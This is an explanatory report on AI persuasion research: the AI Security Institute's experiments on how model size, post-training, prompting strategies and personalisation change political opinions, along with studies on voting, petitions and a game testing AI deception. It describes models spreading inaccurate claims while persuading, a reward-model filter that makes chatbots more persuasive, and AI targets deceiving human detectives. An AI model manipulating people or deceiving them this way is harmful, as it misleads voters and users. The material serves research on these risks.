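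In an invented example, the treated group averages 52 before the conversation and 63 after it, while the control group averages 50 and 51. The treated group ends 12 points higher, but it also began 2 points higher, and about 1.6 of those 2 points would have remained without the conversation. The estimated effect is therefore 12 minus 1.6, or 10.4 points.

The study's average effect was 9.4 points. Written messages also persuaded people, but less than conversations did. In the winter experiment, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points compared with the control group. A conversation with the same model moved people 2.94 points more than the message did (95% interval 1.45 to 4.43). In April, a message by GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, moved readers 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.60 (2.55 to 4.65).

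Conversation was therefore about 50% more persuasive than a written message. But it also took much longer and contained far more text, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the interaction itself. Being able to answer Helen's worry about wrongful stops gives a model an advantage over a leaflet, but so does giving her much more to read.

### Why the experiments needed so many people

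An effect of 9 points is easy to detect. The study's main questions were about differences between models, which are often only a point or two, and individual opinions vary much more than that. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. The number 1.96 sets the usual limit on false alarms, so when there is no real difference, researchers will report one only 5% of the time. The number 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning it will detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five.

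For illustration, with a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 1 point, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 625, or about 9,800 people per group. Comparing two models would take nearly 20,000 people.

Asking participants for their opinion before the conversation reduces the number of participants needed. Much of the spread in the second ratings comes from disagreement that already existed, which the first ratings capture. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the required number is multiplied by 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which brings it to about 3,500 per group.

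These inputs are close to what happened in the study. They imply a spread of 15 points after accounting for the first rating. The published margin of error for a comparison between two versions of GPT-4o in April implies about 15.5.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a smaller effect takes many more people. On the same assumptions, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.43 points, the estimated effect of personalisation, takes about 19,000. An experiment with 200 people per group would miss a real 3-point difference about half the time. This may be why, as Hackenburg and colleagues noted, smaller studies had not found the advantage of conversation over written messages.

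### Larger models

The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training on a large body of text. The largest model, xAI's Grok-3, probably used more than 60,000 times as much computation as the smallest, a version of the Chinese model Qwen.

Commercial models differ in size and also in post-training, the further training that shapes how they behave, whose details developers do not publish. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers trained ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Any remaining differences would come mainly from size.

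Among these ten, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in computation (1.42 to 2.25). Across all 17 models, it rose by 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). In the winter experiment, the smallest Qwen model moved people by 1.24 points, which may have been due to chance. The largest version of Llama, a family of open models from Meta, moved them by 8.70.

Among commercial models and others with their developers' own post-training, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Size may still matter for these models, but its effect cannot be separated from that of everything else their developers did using these data. In April, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 had an effect of 11.76 points, larger than those of GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), which were probably much bigger models.

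Hackenburg and colleagues put most emphasis on the comparison between this GPT-4o and one released seven months earlier. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive (2.91 to 4.09), although the two were probably the same size. The researchers predicted from the trend across all models that using 100 times as much computation as the largest models of the time would add only 3.19 points. They concluded that future gains in persuasiveness are more likely to come from post-training than from size.

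The conclusion is reasonable, but the numbers are closer than they look. Doubling the interval for a tenfold increase gives 2.14 to 4.26 points for a hundredfold increase, a range that includes 3.50. The prediction also assumes that the trend stays linear well beyond the models tested. OpenAI has not published the size of either version of GPT-4o, so outsiders have to estimate it. The study's supplement gives an estimate of the computation behind GPT-4o that is four times the one in its main text.

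### Training a model to persuade

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, or whether the changes had anything to do with persuasion. The researchers themselves therefore tried to make models more persuasive, using two methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good examples. The researchers excluded conversations from the weaker models in the winter experiment. For the rest, they predicted each person's final opinion from their first rating, the issue and facts such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained new models on about 9,300 of them. This method selects conversations that were unexpectedly persuasive, but also ones in which the person happened to be in a mood to agree.

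In reward modelling, a separate model learns to predict how persuasive a reply will be. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the winter experiment to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how far the person's opinion would move by the end. Each time a participant wrote a message, the model talking to them drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

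In March the researchers tried both methods, separately and together, on a small and a large Llama model. Imitation added 0.26 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.17 to 0.69). The filter added 2.32 points (1.89 to 2.75) to an average of 7.3. Combining the two had no detectable extra benefit.

The small model gained most from the filter. Its effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points, the 51% increase reported in the study's abstract. Without the filter, the large Llama model, trained with about 50 times as much computation, had an effect of 7.64 points. Filtering the small model's replies therefore increased persuasion more than switching to the much larger model did, and made the small model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

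AISI credited the gains to "post-training on validated examples of persuasive conversations". The effective method was to generate many replies and have a trained judge choose among them. Training models to copy successful persuaders, which AISI's description could suggest, made little or no difference.

The result is only limited evidence that anyone with a laptop could build a highly persuasive chatbot. The small model could run on a laptop, but in the experiment it relied on a judge made from GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's service. That training required tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. An open model might also work as the judge, but the study did not test one.

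The filter did much less for the commercial models. It had no detectable effect on them in March and added 0.80 points in April (0.33 to 1.26). The combined estimate was 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05), on top of an average of 9.8 points. The researchers suggest that these models' draft replies are more alike, so the judge has less to choose from. For the strongest models, this kind of training added less than the trend predicts from a tenfold increase in computation. The claim that post-training matters more than size rests mainly on the small Llama model and the two versions of GPT-4o.

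### Instructions and the number of claims

The experiments varied the model's instructions, which are far easier to change than its training. In each persuasive conversation, the model normally followed one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as it could. The others described strategies from research on political persuasion, including deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen at length before they argue.

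The table gives each strategy's effect compared with the simple instruction, averaged over the experiments. The intervals below the top two rows are calculated from the published standard errors. The last column gives the average number of checkable factual claims models made per conversation in April.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Difference in points (95% interval) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
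| Information | Present facts and evidence, especially ones new to the user | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about other people's experiences | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) | 6.9 |
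| Simple instruction | Be as persuasive as possible | Comparison | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the user's own moral values | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 (−1.96 to −1.10) | 2.4 |

The information strategy had an effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the simple instruction's 8.34. Deep canvassing did worst, even though it produced some of the longest conversations. Models may be bad at it, since people may not believe that a machine is really listening. The result is therefore weak evidence about human canvassers, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

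The researchers also checked whether the models had followed their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 conversations, and for each set of instructions it gave the highest average score to the intended strategy. No human graders confirmed this.

The researchers attribute the pattern to information density, their term for the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). They estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. In many of these comparisons, the more persuasive conversations also contained more false claims, but the models did not seem to persuade people because the claims were false.

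GPT-4o did most of the counting. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers repeated the analysis using participants' own ratings of how much they had learned and found the same pattern. People in information-heavy conversations generally felt that they had learned more.

However, the number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness. In April, the norms strategy produced nearly three times as many claims as the simple instruction but was slightly less persuasive. Under the information strategy, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved people 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them 15.5. The reward-model filter added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the filter added.

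The researchers randomly assigned the instructions each model received, but not the number of claims it made. The information strategy also told models to make a logical case, clear up misconceptions and use analogies, any of which might have made them more persuasive. To isolate the effect of the claims, researchers would have to vary their number while keeping the rest of the argument the same. The experiments do show that asking a model for facts and evidence makes it more persuasive, so people can use the technique without knowing why it works.

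Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that models might be more persuasive than even elite human persuaders, because models can produce facts much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with ordinary people, successful amateur persuaders and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive.

### Personalisation

Many people worry that AI will tailor political arguments to each voter. After the Brexit referendum and the US election of 2016, newspapers reported that the company Cambridge Analytica had used personal data to tailor messages to voters. The researchers tested three ways of tailoring arguments.

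In the winter experiment, some models saw the participant's first rating and their reasons for it. In March, the researchers also included personal details in about half of the conversations used for supervised fine-tuning. These details included age, gender, education, ideology, party, trust in AI and how important the person considered the issue. In March and April, the researchers gave the same kind of information to the judge that chose between replies.

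Across all these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of them added as much as 1 point in any experiment. The gain from personalisation is probably real and could matter in a campaign that reaches millions, but asking the model for facts added five times as much.

An ordinary conversation is already personal to some extent. If Helen mentions wrongful stops, any competent model can respond to that worry, even if it hasn't read her answers beforehand. The experiments therefore measured what personal details supplied in advance add to a conversation in which people can raise their own concerns. They did not test a system that had months of conversations with someone to draw on, or one that had to choose a single message for someone who would not reply.

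### The most persuasive combination

A real campaign could use several of these methods at once. To estimate their combined effect, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination of AI model, training, instructions and personalisation. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects and looked at how much people's views had actually changed. They based each conversation's prediction on other data to avoid picking conversations that had gone well by luck.

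The effect in these 500 conversations was 15.9 points, 69% above the average of 9.4. The researchers did not publish an uncertainty interval, but with this many conversations it is probably about 1.5 points in either direction. The models made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, four times the average.

Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, the effect was 26.1 points (26.5 in the preprint), compared with an average of 15.2 for such people across the study. Opponents have more room to move, since someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80 points and someone who starts at 90 by only 10. A shift of 26 points could take a person from clear opposition to roughly neutral, so the result does not mean that most opponents became supporters.

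### What remained after a month

The researchers contacted participants in the winter experiment again a month later. To measure how long the effect lasted, they compared people who had talked to GPT-4o or read its message with a control group, including only participants who had answered both times.

| What people did | Immediate effect | Effect after a month (95% interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
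| Conversation on one of the ten polling statements | 8.80 | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
| Conversation on a statement from the larger set | 8.99 | 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |
| Written message on one of the ten polling statements | 6.05 | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |

If a conversation raises a group's average rating from 50 to 60, and 36% or 42% of that shift remains after a month, the estimated one-month effect is 3.6 or 4.2 points. The group's average would then be about 54, provided the control group stayed at 50.

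The same calculation for the most persuasive combination gives 5.7 to 6.7 points. This estimate is more speculative because the follow-up covered only the older version of GPT-4o. Nobody measured whether the change in opinion fades faster or more slowly after a conversation with a stronger model that makes many more claims.

The follow-up also partly addresses a common doubt about such experiments, that participants give the answer they think the researchers want. A person might do this at the end of a session, but has less reason to keep giving that answer a month later, after reading that the AI was trying to persuade them. At least part of the immediate shift was therefore probably a real change of opinion.

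However, conversation's advantage over the written message fell from almost 3 points immediately afterwards to 0.17 points a month later. The estimate for the written message is imprecise, so conversation may still have had a modest lasting advantage, or none.

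## Accuracy, political knowledge and whether laboratory persuasion carries over to elections

The models in the institute's persuasion experiments were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts and evidence, but about a fifth of their claims were wrong. In another of the institute's studies, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine. Neither study recorded how anyone voted, so they don't show how much of the persuasion would carry over to a real campaign.

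### How the researchers checked 466,769 claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used language models for most of the fact-checking. GPT-4o processed the 668,823 messages that models had sent in the persuasive conversations and listed every checkable claim, such as "The Netherlands tried this in 2019" but not "your privacy matters". A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and they got much the same results when they used the average score instead.

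The two professional fact-checkers who had checked the claim counts also scored the same 198 messages for accuracy. Their scores agreed closely with the model's (correlation 0.84, 95% interval 0.79 to 0.88). However, all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and other models had the lowest accuracy scores. The researchers also picked messages spread evenly from wholly wrong to wholly right, and agreement is easier on such a sample than on ordinary messages, most of which are broadly correct. A high correlation also doesn't show whether the model was too strict or too lenient overall, since a checker that scored every message ten points too low would correlate just as well. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the exact share of false claims.

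### What happened to accuracy as persuasion rose

Across all the experiments, 81% of claims counted as accurate. Some of the newest models did much worse. In March, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate. That was about the same share as for a small Llama model and roughly 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

Of the eight instructions, the one to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive, but it also produced more errors. It cut the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in March and from 82% to 72% in April.

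The table compares changes in persuasion, in points on the agreement scale, with changes in the percentage of claims that were accurate.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama models with a judge choosing their most persuasive replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (may be chance) | +4.89 |
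| Large Llama model told to make up information | −0.73 (may be chance) | −2.51 |

Among the open models that had the same further training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy therefore applies to particular techniques, not to every increase in persuasion.

Accuracy fell most when the researchers combined the most persuasive techniques. In those conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the study. The models also made four times as many claims as usual, so these conversations averaged about seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

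### Whether false claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that errors are a by-product of pushing a model to produce many claims, since it may run out of things it knows and start making mistakes. Another possible explanation is that falsehoods might persuade better than facts, because a model that invents evidence can invent whatever would best convince the listener.

The most direct test of whether false claims are more persuasive was the instruction to make up information, in the last row of the table. It did not make the model more persuasive, but it was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also compared all the conditions statistically and found that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive.

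Later work with newer models supports this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with debating champions, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", and false claims, like true ones, left people feeling that they had learned a lot.

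The same researchers came closer to isolating the effect of the volume of information. They limited an AI to the message length and writing speed of the human debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it became 4.2 points less persuasive, which made it no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The restriction also cut the number of words, so the result does not prove that making fewer claims caused the drop.

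The data thus give no evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. David Rand, a senior author of the persuasion experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". But if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, they contributed to the result in proportion to their number, and removing them would probably make a model less persuasive unless true claims replaced them. Rand also told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

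Other researchers have not always found that information makes models more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the institute's information instruction, word for word, to seven newer models that talked to Americans about immigration and the minimum wage. The instruction made Claude and Grok models somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect. In their exploratory analysis, heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with persuasion, but suggesting practical actions, such as calling a state representative, was strongly associated with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans*, which also used recent models, still found a close link between claims and persuasion. It is therefore uncertain whether the most persuasive models will continue to make the most claims, and so the most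 errors.

### What people learn when they ask a chatbot about politics

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the topic and the side. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead examines people who consult chatbots for their own purposes. The team, most of whom worked at the institute, surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social grade.

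Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs, which amounts to 13% of eligible voters. The researchers describe this as seeking information relevant to an electoral choice, but the question covered "UK current affairs or political issues", including the election, over the past four weeks, so someone who had asked ChatGPT to explain a news story about water companies would have said yes. When asked separately where they had found out about politics, 9% of people named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media.

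Among people who had used chatbots for politics, about 87% called the information accurate and 62% thought the chatbot was politically neutral. About 40% said it had affected how likely they were to vote, and most of these said it had made them more likely to. These answers can't show that the chatbot changed anything, because people are poor judges of what influenced them.

To measure the effect on knowledge, the team ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics. In the main trial, the team randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine. Participants then rated the statements again.

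Research raised people's belief in the true statements and lowered their belief in the false ones, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20. Research also moved both groups slightly towards progressive views, so the chatbots' effect was no more slanted than that of the search results.

The paper's claim that knowledge rose "to the same extent" is a little stronger than the data support. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference smaller than 0.05, on their statistical model's scale, as negligible. They estimated that chatbots raised knowledge by 0.02 more than search did, but the interval around that estimate ran from −0.09 to 0.13. To establish equivalence, the whole interval would have to fall between −0.05 and 0.05. Since the average benefit of doing research was 0.26, chatbots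 could have been worse than search by about a third of that benefit, or better by half.

Experiments in the United States had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had Americans look up crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that drew on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums and compared it with a digital version of the guide. Voters who had the chatbot were better at answering in-depth questions about the measures and less overconfident.

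All these results concern chatbots that nobody had set up to mislead. Luettgau and colleagues add that they left out models known for a strong political slant. They also note that many search engines now put an AI summary above the search results, which blurs the comparison between chatbots and search engines.

### Why both results can be true

Suppose a chatbot answers a woman's question about a proposed congestion charge with six true facts in favour and none against. She would do better on a test of those facts, and she would probably also support the charge more. The information study would correctly record a gain in knowledge, and the persuasion experiments would correctly record a change of opinion.

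The two studies also used different comparisons. Luettgau and colleagues tested whether a chatbot leaves people worse informed than a search engine does, while Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a political conversation changes opinions more than a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as dogs. A search engine might also have changed opinions more than a conversation about dogs.

In a further trial in the information study, GPT-4o told to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing beliefs affected participants' knowledge no differently from an ordinary GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the persuasion findings, but it is poor evidence that a chatbot arguing consistently for one side would leave its users' beliefs unchanged. The researchers had the persuasive version argue for a side picked at random, which half the time was the side the participant already favoured. The analysis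 measured average belief in true and false statements regardless of which side the model had argued for, so effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The reassuring result therefore depends on who controls the chatbot and what they want from it. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, concluded that common fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", but added that models were becoming more persuasive and that their real-world effects needed monitoring.

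### Experiments with real candidates

Many people have hardly thought about policy questions such as facial recognition, but voters usually have firmer views on a presidential candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Nature* published the study on the same day that the institute's persuasion experiments appeared in *Science*, and Rand was a senior author of both papers.

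Two months before the American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in tests from the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The researchers do not know how much of the difference between countries comes from the candidates, the electorates or the timing, but the American result suggests that chatbots have smaller effects when people have already heard a lot about both candidates.

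Nature Asia (2025) noted that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in real politics is unclear. Knowing this could have made them more guarded than they would be with a chatbot with a hidden purpose, or more patient, since they had agreed to hear an argument.

### From a point on a scale to a vote

A voter who rates Harris at 20 out of 100 and moves to 24 still votes for Trump. Only people who are almost evenly split between the two candidates change their vote after a small shift.

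Lin and colleagues also asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were held that day and how likely they were to vote at all. The figures below compare people who talked to a chatbot supporting the named candidate with people who talked to one supporting the rival. In the stated vote column, one point is 1% of participants. The figures for Canada and Poland are for chatbots given the researchers' standard instructions.

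| Candidate | Would vote for the candidate (95% interval) | Likelihood of voting, among the candidate's own supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Harris (US) | +3.06 (1.75 to 4.37) | +2.13 |
| Trump (US) | +2.22 (1.01 to 3.42) | +2.21 |
| Carney (Canada) | +8.43 (5.06 to 11.79) | +0.45 (may be chance) |
| Poilievre (Canada) | +9.81 (6.74 to 12.87) | +1.55 (may be chance) |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | +9.48 (4.54 to 14.41) | +4.40 |
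| Nawrocki (Poland) | +6.25 (2.21 to 10.30) | −2.04 (may be chance) |

These contrasts combine the effects of two chatbots that pushed voters in opposite directions. On its own, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 2.13 percentage points from before the conversation to after it, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.41 points. A campaign that reproduced these effects with everyone it reached would gain one or two votes per hundred conversations.

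More people change sides on policies. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of participants who supported cheaper state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a real campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. The chatbots had far more time to make the case, with a median of seven turns and about 600 words. A conversation can therefore persuade more people than an advertisement, but the comparison doesn't show that it persuades more per minute of a voter's attention.

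### Turnout and other actions

Getting existing supporters to the polls can win an election without changing anyone's mind. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, talking to a chatbot that backed their candidate made supporters say they were more likely to vote. Most of the increase came from people who had not already said they were certain to vote. The Canadian experiment found no such effect overall. People tend to overstate how likely they are to vote, and the researchers did not check official records of who voted.

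Researchers can observe smaller political acts directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The models also increased donations to the organisations behind the petitions.

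The instruction to provide information about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition, but the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign it. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for the most effective strategy, a mixture of all the others. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

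The researchers found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinion and its effect on signing a petition, and concluded that studies of attitudes may badly misjudge effects on behaviour. This is a serious concern for the institute's larger persuasion study, which measured only attitudes. However, the correlation was calculated from only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. Even the larger set is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the experiments could have missed a moderate link. Signing a petition already on screen is also much easier than going out to vote.

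*AI out-persuades expert humans* compares Claude Opus 4.6 with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. After talking to the AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

### How long the effect lasts

Voters often make up their minds weeks before polling day, and a conversation can change their vote only if its effect lasts until then. In the institute's first persuasion experiment, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* found that about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained more than a month later.

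*AI out-persuades expert humans* had a longer follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after participants had discussed a policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations was also undetectable about four and a half months later.

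A campaign would therefore need to reach people shortly before they vote, or reach them repeatedly. None of these experiments had one chatbot pursue the same political goal with the same person over several weeks. Repetition might strengthen the effect or keep it from fading, or people might tire of the subject. The effect of repetition is the largest gap in the evidence on newer models, and it matters more as people get used to talking to the same assistant every day.

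### Whether voters would have the conversation

Every effect described so far was measured in people who had agreed to talk, most of whom were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues describe people's attention as a "critical bottleneck", because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the ones people are least likely to have voluntarily.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier paper by Chen, Kalla, Le and three other researchers, treats persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. The researchers used simulations to combine the cost of reaching people with the chance of persuading them. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

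This saving is useful but modest. The researchers concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, because it was hard to expose many voters to them, but that the risk would grow as more people used them. They tested Claude 3.5, which was about as persuasive as human-made campaign messages. The newer models that beat advertisements should lower the cost of persuasion further if reaching voters costs the same.

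A rough calculation shows why reach matters so much:

votes gained = voters × share who have the conversation × change in stated vote × share of the change that lasts

In a hypothetical electorate of 30 million, a campaign would gain 2,000 votes if 1% of voters had the conversation, 2% of those changed their vote and a third of the changes lasted until polling day. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the gain to 4,000 votes, while reaching 20% of voters with the original chatbot would raise it to 40,000. No campaign in these studies has come near that reach, but the owner of a popular assistant already has an audience of that size.

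Most people do not currently use assistants for political debate. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined real conversations that touched on politics and found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' turns. People asked about public institutions, taxes, courts and wars, and much of the work involved official documents. This is evidence of how people choose to use assistants, but it does not show whether the answers changed their opinions. Someone who uses a chatbot to help fill in a benefits form might still pick up a political slant from its answers without asking for an argument.

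People who volunteer for a study may also differ from those who do not. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026), a methods paper, describes how such differences can change the treatment itself. Random assignment shows the effect of being assigned a conversation, but participants help shape what is said, so a therapist and an internet troll will have very different conversations with the same chatbot. If the people in a trial are more patient than the electorate, voters would have different conversations, and the trial's average effect may not apply to them.

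### Rival messages and the case against alarm

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, an opinion piece for Transformer, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that AI is nowhere near deciding elections. He accepts that the institute's models were persuasive, but points out that participants were paid, that political messages compete for attention, and that people discount information from sources they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers.

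The first two objections are strong, and the persuasion researchers largely share them. The evidence on distrust is mixed. In the persuasion experiments, people who began by disagreeing shifted their views more than average, and *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But participants in those experiments could not switch to a source they preferred. If Conservatives came to see a chatbot as biased towards Labour, many would stop using it, which an experiment that assigns people to chatbots can't measure.

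Simon and Sacha Altay had earlier reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not appear, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. This is a fair correction to the predictions, but it is weaker evidence about later elections, because models have become more persuasive and more people use them. A shift of a few tenths of a percentage point could also decide a close election, yet would be almost impossible to detect in the result.

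Lin and colleagues had each American participant talk to a chatbot for only one candidate. In a real campaign, both sides have chatbots, and a voter in a swing state might hear from both. If the two campaigns reached similar numbers of people with similar tools, much of the effect would cancel out. But *AI out-persuades expert humans* warns that when both sides depend on the same few models, the companies that build them could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

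Simon thinks that careless use of AI by governments, parties and the news media could harm democracy more than any attempt to swing votes, because people may stop trusting elections to be fair even if nobody has interfered with them. Luettgau and colleagues measured trust in institutions, experts and the media before and after participants looked up facts with a chatbot or a search engine, and found no clear change in either group. But a 20-minute session could hardly have produced the slow loss of trust that Simon worries about.

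## Tests of AI deception and sycophancy with human participants

The institute's persuasion experiments tested whether AI models could change people's opinions. It has also studied whether a chatbot can get information out of someone who has a reason to withhold it, whether chatbots disclose that they are AI, and whether they tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Of these three, only the work on withheld information put people in live conversation with a chatbot. Participants in the disclosure study wrote or recorded questions but never talked to a model, and the sycophancy experiment had no human participants.

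### How the deduction game works

The game, which the AI Security Institute described in its research agenda, is a social deduction game like the party game Werewolf, in which players try to find out what someone is hiding. A detective chats freely with a target and tries to work out the target's gender. The researchers have told the target either to be honest or to deceive, and the detective has to judge from the answers whether the target is being honest.

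Suppose the target is a woman called Ruth, who is told to deceive. The detective asks what she wore to the last wedding she went to, and she says a navy suit. The detective then asks where she bought it and whether it needed altering. Ruth has to invent details that fit what she has already said, and a mistake may expose her. At the end, the detective decides whether Ruth is a man or a woman.

The researchers built the most humanlike chatbot they could, and it can play either the detective or the target. It has no gender, so they presumably assign it one when it plays the target. The detective's success rate measures different things depending on who is playing.

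| Detective | Target | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | How well people see through one another, the baseline for AI |
| AI | Person | How well AI uncovers something a person may be hiding |
| Person | AI | How well AI hides something from a person (a low rate means it hides it well) |

A detective who guessed at random would be right about half the time. To count as better than people, an AI detective has to beat human detectives as well as chance.

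People who manipulate others for gain usually want secrets more valuable than someone's gender, such as a password or the dates when a house will be empty. Researchers could not ethically have a chatbot extract these from thousands of people. Revealing one's gender in a game does little damage, so the institute can study similar questioning "without exposing human users to harm". The answer is also easy to check.

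But gender is an imperfect substitute for a secret such as a password, which nobody can work out from its owner's writing style. A detective may guess someone's gender from their interests or phrasing even if they avoid revealing it. A model trained on vast amounts of text may be particularly good at such guesses, in which case its wins would come partly from inference and not only from manipulation. People would probably also guard a password more carefully.

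### The result Gausen reported

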